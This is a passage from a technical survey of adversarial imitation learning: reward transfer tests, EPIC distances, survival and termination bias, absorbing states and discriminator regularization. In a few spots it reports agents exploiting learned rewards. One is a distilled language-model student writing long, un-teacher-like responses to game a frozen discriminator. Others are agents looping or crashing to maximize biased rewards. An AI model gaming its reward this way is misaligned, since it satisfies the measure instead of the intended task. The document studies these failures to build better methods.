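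Sapora and colleagues trained new agents on the final rewards of a GAIL-style method, in the same environments as the demonstrations. The method had 100 expert trajectories, and its discriminator took only states as input. On Ant, the new agents ended with a negative score. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well below the expert's level.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

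A retraining test can fail because the reward is wrong or because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed to optimize a good one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to compare a learned reward with the true one without training an agent.

Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), begins by removing any shaping. It replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) with

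R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward R(s,a,s′) falls by 1, but so does R(s,A,S′), which the formula subtracts, so the change cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so 0 means the rewards are equivalent, 0.71 means they are uncorrelated, and 1 means they are exact opposites.

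Gleave and colleagues used EPIC to compare rewards in Fu and colleagues' maze. They trained AIRL for a million steps on a large set of expert demonstrations, repeated this five times and kept the best run. For comparison, they learned rewards by regression on the true reward and from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They froze each reward and trained nine new agents on it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They computed the distances below on transitions from a mixture of random and expert behavior.

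| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained with the reward | New agents, same maze | New agents, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.03 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Trajectory comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL policies solved the maze, but new agents trained on the same rewards did not, even with the wall in its original place. PPO did not cause the failure, since it did well with the other rewards. The state-action reward's distance of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.6 with the true reward, so on these transitions it tended to be higher where the true reward was lower. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions the original policy takes but fail on those a new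 agent takes.

The state-only result contradicts that of Fu and colleagues, whose reward worked almost as well as the true one after the wall moved. The implementations differ in several ways, possibly including the length of training. In later experiments on similar mazes, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats AIRL's reward as learned only after four million steps, four times as many as Gleave and colleagues used. If training length explains the contradiction, a policy can perform well long before the learned reward is good.

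EPIC can miss a difference between two rewards if the transitions it is computed on rarely reach the states where they differ. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward they call Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a false goal that gives a higher reward than the real one. Random and expert behavior both rarely go near the false goal, so the distance computed on either set of transitions alone was below 0.02. A mixture of the two behaviors visited it more often and gave a distance of 0.40. EPIC also needs the true reward, or a good substitute, which is usually available only in benchmarks.

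### Keeping old mistakes in view

If forgetting is the problem, the discriminator should keep training on the agent's past behavior. DARL, a method by Luo and colleagues, goes further by saving a discriminator every five rounds and using the average of all their rewards. It also encodes the state and action separately and trains the encoders so that their outputs contain as little information as possible about the next state. This makes it harder for the discriminator to learn a reward tied to the original dynamics.

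One experiment tested frozen rewards by training a new agent in simulated environments with altered gravity. It measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether the agent's latest update was an improvement. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

| Reward | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with all past samples | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
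| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Agents trained on DARL's rewards did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while the other rewards failed to produce a working policy. The measure probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because each reward is evaluated on the agents it produced, and steadily improving agents give clearer comparisons than stuck ones. On HalfCheetah, DARL without the penalty on dynamics information could still train a new agent in the original environment but not in the altered ones. Saving old discriminators therefore seems to help with forgetting, but transfer to new dynamics also needed the penalty.

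Storing old samples helped GAIL on three of the four tasks. It may do more than prevent forgetting, because it also changes the discriminator's optimum. Suppose the agent at the junction now takes the bridge 80% of the time, as the expert does, but half of the agent samples in each batch come from older agents that took it only 50% of the time. The discriminator then compares the expert's 80% with a mixture of 65%. Its best log-odds are 0.21 for the bridge and −0.56 for the tunnel, so the reward is no longer flat. The drawback is that the agent can now earn more reward by taking the bridge more often than the expert does.

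Sapora and colleagues used a buffer of all past trajectories, trained five discriminators against five different policies and averaged the rewards, and occasionally reset a policy to random behavior, less often as training went on. The resets expose the discriminators to the mistakes of untrained policies again. New agents trained on the resulting rewards did much better, though they learned slowly on Walker and Ant.

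To speed this up, Sapora and colleagues added a shaping term found by an evolutionary search. In each of 300 generations, the search tried 64 potentials and favored those with which a new agent learned fastest. Using the expert's value function, in theory the ideal potential, slowed learning on three of the four bodies, perhaps because that function is accurate only in states a skilled agent visits. With the evolved shaping, new agents also did better than cloned policies when 5% of their actions were random or their limbs had different lengths. The search requires so many practice runs that it makes sense only with a simulator that takes little compute.

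The same problem occurs when a smaller language model, the student, learns to imitate the responses of a stronger one, the teacher. In one experiment, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a discriminator against a fixed student, then froze the discriminator and used it as the student's reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. The student stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training alongside it. The frozen discriminator had seen only one version of the student, so this was a harder test than freezing a discriminator after joint training.

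In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) replaced half of each discriminator batch with responses from earlier versions of the student. If a student switches from making up facts to refusing to answer, a discriminator trained only on fresh responses gets little training on made-up facts, even though the student could easily start producing them again. Keeping old responses raised scores on chat benchmarks by one to two percentage points and reduced the number of times the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance during training from six to one. Ma and colleagues also prove that old samples improve the reward estimate only if they reduce its variance by more than the squared bias they introduce. They trained the student and discriminator together, so their results don't show that a new student could learn from the final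 discriminator.

### Soft actor-critic and AIRL

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can affect the reward as well as the policy. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yangchun Zhang and colleagues replaced AIRL's usual algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC) and updated the policy several times for each discriminator update. On four simulated movement tasks, this version learned much faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's performance. But new agents trained on its frozen rewards in changed environments did poorly.

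Their explanation is that SAC's entropy bonus leaks into the reward. Suppose the true reward r depends only on the state, and α is the weight on entropy. They derive the learned reward as

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γα E[log π(a′|s′)].

The last term is the expert policy's average log-probability at the next step. It varies with the policy and the next state, so the reward depends on the original dynamics. Without an entropy bonus, this term disappears and only ordinary shaping remains.

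This derivation assumes that the expert maximizes ordinary return while the learner also maximizes entropy. If the expert maximized entropy too, with the same weight, the extra term would appear on both sides of the equation and cancel. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between expert and learner more than a fault in SAC. AIRL's own reward already includes −log π, so SAC adds a second entropy bonus. The experiments don't isolate either effect, because PPO and SAC differ in many other ways.

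The remedy is to use PPO while AIRL learns the reward, then SAC to train a new agent on the frozen reward, because each algorithm works best at that stage. Zhang's group tested this combination on three pairs of mazes and on ants with disabled or lengthened legs. It did best overall and came close to SAC agents trained on the true reward. Rewards saved at six different points late in training all transferred well, so the result probably wasn't due to a lucky stopping point. TD3, which has no entropy bonus, was not a good substitute because its imitation results varied widely between runs.

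### Passing the test for the wrong reasons

A new agent can succeed even when the learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A new agent still goes to A, and the error appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent chooses C over B.

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They compared a linear maximum-entropy reward with a neural-network version of AIRL that uses the discriminator's log-odds directly. New PPO agents trained on the frozen AIRL reward reached their destinations in 59.1% of episodes, a higher rate than with the linear reward. AIRL also predicted the next moves of unfamiliar ships more accurately.

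But the complete routes from the AIRL reward were 12 to 14 times the correct length, whereas those from the linear reward were 0.77 times the correct length. Planning with the linear model's dynamic programming did not fix AIRL's routes, which still strayed up to 947 km from the real ones. Reaching a destination is evidently much easier than traveling there as a captain would.

Inspecting a learned reward can reveal errors even when the agent trained on it succeeds. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined rewards they had trained by regression on the true reward, which should be easier than learning from a discriminator. In one small grid world, an agent earned 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. A map of which pixels affected the learned reward suggested that it depended only on whether a goal block was visible. They confirmed this with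 artificial images. The learned reward was close to 1 when they deleted the block, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they added another block, even as the agent reached one of them.

New agents trained on this reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the grid with two goals. But they would fail badly if the grid contained an object that erased the goal blocks, because they would be rewarded for going to that object. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward mostly tracked the score display. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the reward became much noisier, but a new agent trained on it still did fairly well. Inspecting a reward can therefore show what it responds to, but doesn't reliably predict whether an agent trained on it will behave well.

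### Recombining dynamics and goals

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses a more specific kind of transfer. For example, the demonstrations might show a healthy robot walking and running, but a damaged robot only walking. The aim is then to learn a reward for the damaged robot running, which no complete demonstration covers.

ConTraIRL trains one network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal. The dynamics network learns to give expert states similar representations if they share the same dynamics and phase of the task, such as standing or running, even if their goals differ, and to separate states that differ in dynamics or phase. The goal network does the same with goals in place of dynamics. The method needs phase, dynamics and goal labels from the environment. The reward for a state is its similarity to the average expert state with the same dynamics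 and phase, plus its similarity to the average expert state with the same goal and phase. As in GAIL, the agent learns to resemble the expert while the networks learn to tell the two apart.

On unseen combinations, ConTraIRL scored 0.93 on the ant, 0.95 on HalfCheetah, 0.96 on Walker and 0.97 on Swimmer, where 1 is the expert's score. The best competing method scored between 0.89 and 0.92. Separating the two factors greatly improved the scores, as a version with a single network scored 0.27 on the ant and about 0.6 on HalfCheetah and Walker. In simulated tasks where a robot had to feed a person, give them a drink or scratch an itch around unfamiliar obstacles, ConTraIRL succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 31% for the next best method.

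These scores do not come from a frozen reward, because ConTraIRL, like the joint method of Hao and colleagues, uses data from the target environment while it is still learning the reward. It trains an agent there alongside the others and receives 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in the target. The HalfCheetah score depended heavily on these states, falling from 0.95 with 20% of the trajectory's states to 0.53 with 10%, 0.27 with 5%, and 0.04 with none.

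## How the sign of the reward biases agents toward surviving or ending the episode

If an episode can end early, an agent may score well without learning anything from the demonstrations. When falling over ends an episode, for example, any reward that is always positive teaches a robot to stay upright. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) described this kind of bias and proposed a correction. It depends on how an algorithm converts the discriminator's output into a reward:

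| Reward | Sign | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used by GAIL | Always positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | Always negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D), the log-odds | Either | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards increase with D, so each is highest for the step that looks most like the expert's. They differ in whether they make taking another step better than ending the episode.

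### Looping and giving up

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the expert finishes a task in 20 steps, which ends the episode. Under the reward −log(1 − D), an agent that copies the expert well, with D = 0.9 at every step, earns 2.30 per step and a discounted total of about 42. An agent that loops without finishing, with D = 0.5, earns only 0.69 per step but does so forever, for a discounted total of about 69. The reward therefore creates a survival bias, favoring the loop even though the discriminator scores each of its steps as less expert-like.

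The preference can persist even if the loop includes a move the expert never makes. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal. An agent takes a detour, returning once from the middle to the start before reaching the goal. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the first move, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. After discounting, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The direct route earns more only if the discount factor is below about 0.73.

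The reward log D biases agents toward ending the episode, which is called termination bias. An agent that fails after one step with D = 0.5 loses 0.69. An agent that completes the 20-step run at D = 0.9 loses only 0.11 per step but about 1.9 in total, so failing immediately gives a higher return.

Either bias can help or hurt, depending on the task. Survival bias helps a hopping robot, which should keep its episodes long, while a bias toward ending the episode helps a robot arm that should reach a block quickly.

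### The zero after the last step

Both biases come from the way reinforcement learning treats the end of an episode. The algorithm values an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and it sets that second part to zero when the episode ends. A designer writing a reward by hand can avoid trouble by choosing the other rewards with this zero in mind, but a discriminator's rewards aren't chosen that way. If they are all positive, zero is lower than the value of continuing, and if they are all negative, it is higher.

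Adding a constant c to the reward at every step has the same effect as applying a penalty of c/(1 − γ) when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.69 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 69.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic, or DAC, replaces the zero with a learned reward. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state and stays there. An extra input to the networks is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, and the absorbing state's other inputs are all 0. The algorithm adds the absorbing state to the expert's finished episodes as well as the agent's, so the discriminator can learn whether ending an episode is something the expert does. The value of the last action becomes

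r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ).

A program could compute this sum directly, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that much less stable than letting the agent's value network learn it.

In the looping example, only the expert's data contain the absorbing state, so the discriminator gives it a high score. If D is 0.9 there, an agent that finishes earns 2.30 per step afterward, for a total of 230, compared with 69 for looping.

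The correction also works for the agent that prefers to fail. That agent reaches the absorbing state after one step and the expert reaches it after 20, so the state takes up 99% of the agent's discounted time and 82% of the expert's. The best discriminator outputs 0.45 there, so the log D reward is −0.79 per step. Failing immediately now gives a total reward of about −79, while completing the run gives about −67 because it postpones the absorbing state.

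Methods that learn a value function without a separate reward network can make the same mistake. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found in *LS-IQ* that IQ-Learn, a leading method of this type, mishandled absorbing states. Their corrected version did better than existing methods, particularly on tasks with absorbing states. *RAPID* (2025) uses this version to train a drone to fly at high speed from camera images.

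### Tests of Discriminator-Actor-Critic

Kostrikov and colleagues first measured how much an agent could learn from the sign of the reward alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was always 0.69, and trained an agent on the simulated robot Hopper. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a policy trained by behavioral cloning, even though it used no demonstrations.

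This result complicates the retraining test because a new agent that learns nothing from a flat discriminator's log-odds reward can still score fairly well on Hopper if the reward is −log(1 − D) instead.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested tasks where speed matters with a simulated Kuka robot arm and three blocks. The arm had to reach a chosen block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. People provided 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and controller. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent completely failed to imitate them. DAC learned quickly from the same noisy demonstrations. They also tried the absorbing-state correction with AIRL's discriminator, whose log-odds reward is often negative early in training and can make an agent end its episodes to avoid further penalties.

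On average, DAC needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as earlier methods. GAIL took 25 million steps with TRPO and about 10 million with PPO, while DAC outperformed GAIL on every movement task within 1 million. This reduction comes from off-policy training, which reuses stored experience; the absorbing state alone would not produce it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, built a version of DAC without stored experience, and it learned more slowly than GAIL. They suggest that learning the extra reward takes more data.

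### Is the log-odds reward neutral?

Jena and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of using the log-odds reward without changing the environment. They call this reward neutral because it can be positive or negative, and argue that it avoids both biases.

The argument uses an idealized discriminator that assigns a fixed reward R to every expert action. When rewards are positive, it assigns 0 to all other actions. Just before the end of the task, the agent can take the final expert action and receive R once, or alternate forever between wrong and right actions. Alternating gives at least as high a discounted return as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ ≥ about 0.618. With γ = 0.99, its return is about 50 times as high.

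Under a neutral reward, wrong actions receive a reward of −R. Each wrong action in the loop then slightly more than cancels the right one that follows, so the loop's total return is about −0.5R. Ending the episode early with a wrong action also yields a lower return than following the expert to the end.

They tested this in small grid worlds, some of which had wrong ways to end an episode. In one, the agent had to open the red door, but opening any of four doors ended the episode. In another, touching lava ended the episode. The table gives the share of successful episodes across three training runs, each tested on 20 episodes.

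| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Choose the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Log-odds | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The positive reward failed almost everywhere, as expected from survival bias. In the empty room, an agent could succeed every time by ending the episode as soon as possible, without any information from the expert. The log-odds reward did best, but its lead over log D is modest given only three training runs.

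DAC's low score with the four doors supports one of Jena and colleagues' objections to it. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so opening the wrong door instead of the right one at the same moment changes only the reward for that last action. DAC also requires changes to the environment, which may not be possible on a real system.

The neutrality proof assumes that the agent can earn R at any step. An untrained agent that takes the expert's action 30% of the time averages −0.4R per step, so it can raise its total by ending the episode sooner. The idealized discriminator also ignores how often the agent takes each action, whereas a real one lowers the score of actions the agent takes more often than the expert. The average log-odds reward from an optimal discriminator is negative until the agent matches the expert, as the reverse-KL derivation showed.

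The log-odds reward can still bias agents toward ending or prolonging an episode if its sign stays the same for many steps. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and D is 0.3 at every step because the agent still imitates the expert poorly. Each step then gives a reward of −0.85, so continuing for 20 steps returns about −15, while falling over after one step returns −0.85. The opposite bias appears if a weak discriminator gives D = 0.6 to an agent that hovers just short of the goal. Hovering forever returns 40.5, slightly more than the 40.0 for completing the 20-step run at D = 0.9. Further training should eventually lower D for hovering, but until then the agent has no incentive to finish.

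The negative case appears to be common. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, recorded the log of the expert-to-agent density ratio during training on a small version of Space Invaders, and a large fraction of the values lay between −1 and 0. The log-odds reward did slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, but poorly on small arcade games with variable-length episodes. Chirra and colleagues think the mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end the games early.

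The same problem arises in simulated traffic, where a car's episode ends if it crashes or leaves the road. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, point out that the discriminator usually recognizes simulated driving, so the log-odds reward is negative on average and a car can avoid further negative rewards by crashing. A more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, which strengthens the incentive to crash. In earlier work they had added 5 to every reward. With their discount factor of 0.95 and no time limit, this is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for ending an episode.

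Their newer method adjusts the added constant in every training round to keep the average reward at a chosen target. In the same driving network, this lowered the collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. The cars' average distance from their recorded positions after ten seconds barely changed on the first dataset but grew from 8.5 to 9.1 meters on the second. Raising the target too far made the driving safer but less realistic. The constant can alter the best behavior according to the discriminator if the agent can change the length of its episodes, although Konstantinidis and colleagues write that it doesn't. The researchers chose the target, so part of the agents' caution reflects that choice and not a preference learned from human drivers.

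### Eight reward shapes on six tasks

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight functions of D on six simulated control tasks. These are the normalized scores for four of them, from GAIL-style training with PPO and five demonstrations:

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
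| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Log-odds | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

All eight reward functions worked on HalfCheetah and Reacher, which have fixed-length episodes. On the other four tasks, a fall ends the episode, and the supposedly neutral reward failed completely on three of them. D, D² and √D, which are never negative, did about as well as −log(1 − D). The bounded style reward for animated characters is also never negative.

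However, a positive reward did not always work well. The reward e^D, which is never below 1, failed on Ant and did poorly on the other three variable-length tasks. Wang suggests that this high minimum hurts early training, when the agent earns at least 1 even for behavior that looks nothing like the expert's.

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought, but Wang's tasks were very unlikely to reveal it because none of them mainly rewards finishing quickly. Jena and colleagues' grid worlds do reward mainly that, and −log(1 − D) and the log-odds reward ranked in the opposite order there.

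The reinforcement learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the log-odds reward did very well when Wang replaced PPO with TD3. It also worked well with SAC on Ant, Walker and Hopper in experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues. One possible reason is that TD3 and SAC store old experience, so an improving agent can look more like the expert than the stored experience does and earn a positive average reward.

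*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, gives the clearest evidence that the differences come from episode endings. In five of its ten tasks, episodes varied in length, and longer episodes generally meant better behavior. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks. Adding one removed this advantage, and the log-odds reward then did best wherever the demonstrations came from a trained agent. Orsini and colleagues conclude that reward bias accounted for much of the learning when there was no absorbing state.

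### How episode length leaks the task

The rule a benchmark's designer chooses for ending episodes contains information about the task. The documentation for the imitation library gives the example of CartPole, where an agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls. An agent can solve this task by learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward. An algorithm whose rewards already have the right sign will therefore look good at imitation, and one with the wrong sign will look worse than it is.

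*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tasks that test for this bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every step earns 1 in the first task and −1 in the second, and the demonstrations come from an optimal expert. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when long episodes were best, but did worse than random actions when short ones were best. A third implementation did the reverse. All three were meant to implement the same algorithm, so a published comparison with GAIL could depend on which implementation the researchers used.

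Survival bias may also have contributed to GAIL's high scores in Ho and Ermon's original experiments on Hopper, Walker, Ant and the humanoid, where agents score higher when episodes last longer. It can't explain GAIL's success on HalfCheetah, because those episodes have a fixed length.

An absorbing state removes the bias toward a particular sign, but episode endings still leak information. According to the documentation of the imitation library, an absorbing state only lets all algorithms exploit that information equally. The library therefore raises an error by default when a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of variable length. Users can override the check, and the documentation describes cases where that is reasonable. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends only when the robot falls over, the ending reveals little about how to solve the cube.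 Behavioral cloning and DAgger don't need the check because they learn from individual steps.

The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a related toolkit that provides versions of common benchmarks without such clues, including MuJoCo tasks whose episode endings no longer reveal information about the reward. The toolkit also gives Atari games a constant length, but most of them still show the score on the screen, according to the seals package page, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*. The displayed score can also leak information about the reward, as in Michaud and colleagues' Seaquest experiment.

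Fixing the episode length can also make a task harder to learn. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes for their simulated robots, but kept variable lengths for the arcade games because fixed ones significantly lowered performance. They used one of those games to search for a better reward function among 200 candidates proposed by a language model. The best candidate was 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1), where x is the log-odds. Its value is always between 0 and 1, so some of its success on the games may come from survival bias. But it also had a higher average score than the older rewards on the fixed-length robot tasks, where its sign could not have helped.

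## What makes adversarial imitation train reliably

Adversarial training can fail even when every episode has the same length and its ending therefore carries no information. The discriminator may separate the agent from the expert too easily, memorize the demonstrations, or rely on details irrelevant to the task. The discriminator's reward also changes while the agent is learning from it.

### How training goes wrong

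An untrained agent behaves so unlike an expert that a classifier soon tells them apart with near certainty. Suppose D is 0.001 for one of the agent's actions and 0.002 for another. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), differs by only 0.001 between them, so noise in the policy update easily hides which action was better. The log-odds reward differs by 0.69. But once a classifier separates the two datasets, its loss barely depends on how it ranks the agent's bad actions, so the worse action may still get a much higher log-odds reward.

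The discriminator can overfit because the datasets are small. Researchers often keep only every twentieth step of a demonstration to make a benchmark harder, so eleven demonstrations of 1,000 steps each leave 550 state-action pairs. The discriminator can memorize that many pairs and give low scores to everything else, including behavior as good as the expert's.

A discriminator can also use irrelevant details to tell the expert from the agent. If the expert's camera images are slightly darker than the agent's, brightness alone is enough. The agent can't change the lighting, so its reward stays low however well it does the task.

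A reward that changes during training can keep the agent from converging, as a toy example shows. Suppose the expert always stands at position 0, the agent stands at x, and the discriminator scores each position as w times that position. The discriminator adjusts w to lower the agent's score relative to the expert's, while the agent moves in whichever direction raises its score. With a step size of 0.1, each round subtracts 0.1x from w and adds 0.1w to x. The pair (w, x) circles around its equilibrium at zero instead of settling there, because w is still nonzero when the agent reaches 0, so the agent moves past it. The circle's radius grows by 0.5% per round, so a starting radius of 1 becomes about 145 after 1,000 rounds.

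### Limiting the discriminator

A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply between similar inputs. It adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

λ E[ (‖∇D(x)‖ − k)² ].

Here ∇D(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, k is a target for its size, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Depending on the version, the average is over expert samples, agent samples or points between them. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) uses a version with k = 0 and expert samples only. In the toy example, the score's gradient is w, so this version penalizes w². With λ = 0.5, the widening circle becomes a spiral that shrinks toward zero by about 5% per round.

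Spectral normalization instead sets a hard limit by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. With common activation functions such as ReLU, the network is then 1-Lipschitz, meaning the log-odds can change by at most 1 per unit of input distance. If an expert state and an agent state are 0.1 apart, the discriminator can't separate them much further than D = 0.51 and D = 0.49.

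Wasserstein adversarial imitation doesn't use a classifier. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) describes the agent's reward as the output of a 1-Lipschitz network, and the objective as minimizing the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. If the expert's distribution is concentrated at 0 and the agent's at x, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 whether x is 1 or 100, but the Wasserstein distance is x. It therefore shrinks as the agent gets closer to the expert, long before their distributions overlap.

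Off-policy algorithms such as SAC and TD3 give a further reason to limit the slope. They train a value network, Q, on stored experience and then change the policy's actions in the direction that raises Q. Suppose the reward changes by at most L per unit change in the state and action, and a small change in one state-action pair changes the next pair by at most κ times as much. The slope of Q is then at most

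L + γκL + (γκ)²L + … = L / (1 − γκ),

as long as γκ is less than 1. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, the limit is 100L. If the discriminator's reward has no such L, then Q has no limit either, and a spike around one memorized demonstration can send the policy toward actions that the stored experience says nothing about. The guarantee doesn't cover dynamics that amplify small differences, such as a robot losing its balance.

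An information bottleneck limits the information the discriminator can use. An encoder turns each input into a random code, and the classifier receives only the code. The loss penalizes the encoder if the average KL divergence from its codes to a standard normal distribution exceeds a set limit. Suppose the code is a single number with a variance of 1, centered at +m for the expert and −m for the agent. The KL divergence is then m²/2, so a limit of 0.5 allows m = 1, and the classifier can be right at most 84% of the time, even if the original inputs differ completely. This keeps the reward from going flat early in training. It doesn't ensure that the code leaves out irrelevant details, because a difference in brightness that separates the datasets perfectly can help the classifier a lot while adding little KL divergence.

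### Half a million agents

Papers that introduce such remedies usually test them with one set of training choices. Orsini and colleagues built one program with more than 50 adjustable settings, including which of four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven discriminator regularizers to use. They first trained over 120,000 agents, drawing 57 settings at random for each. They then removed the clearly bad options and trained over 250,000 more agents, varying 43 settings. Smaller experiments brought the total above 500,000 agents.

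The ten tasks came from eight environments. Five have simulated bodies that walk or run, and three have a five-fingered robot hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained agents supplied demonstrations for all eight, and people also supplied demonstrations for the door and the hammer, which count as two more tasks. Each learning agent received eleven demonstrations. For every option, the study reports the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. Each score is an agent's average performance over the whole of training, so agents that learn quickly score higher.

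**Reward function.** The log-odds reward was only marginally better than log D on demonstrations from trained agents once an absorbing state removed the effect of episode endings. FAIRL's reward did much worse than the others, mostly with off-policy algorithms. Clipping extreme values helped it significantly, so Orsini and colleagues suspect that its exponential term causes the poor performance.

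**Regularization.** Spectral normalization did best overall. Gradient penalties came close, but so did weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Orsini and colleagues had not seen weight decay or dropout used in adversarial imitation before. Both needed unusually strong settings, such as dropping half of the inputs and three-quarters of the hidden units. Agents did very well on the four easiest walking tasks without a regularizer, but the humanoid and the robot hand needed one.

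Orsini and colleagues got excellent results without any regularizer on the four walking tasks their study shares with an earlier comparison. This contradicts the earlier comparison's conclusion that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty, which was based on one configuration of the other settings. The results may differ partly because the discriminator learned more slowly. Without a regularizer that acts inside the network, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. The Lipschitz argument therefore gives more reason to think that a steep reward can do harm than to think that every task needs an explicit penalty.

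**Discriminator size and form.** A discriminator with one hidden layer worked best on every task, and the layer's width mattered little unless it was very narrow or the demonstrations came from people. AIRL's shaping term made little difference. Subtracting the policy's log-probability, as AIRL does, hurt performance significantly, mainly because it worked badly with SAC's stored experience. Orsini and colleagues point out that AIRL's designers added these parts to recover a transferable reward, which the study did not test. A researcher who follows the study's advice to use a plain classifier gives up the part of the network that is meant to be used after training.

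Observation normalization, which rescales each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm. It helped a lot in some environments and hurt in others. The best source for the mean and standard deviation, either the demonstrations or the agent's own experience, also varied. On the ant task and some others, the effect of normalization depended strongly on the regularizer. This is unsurprising for regularizers that penalize the discriminator's slope, because rescaling an input changes that slope.

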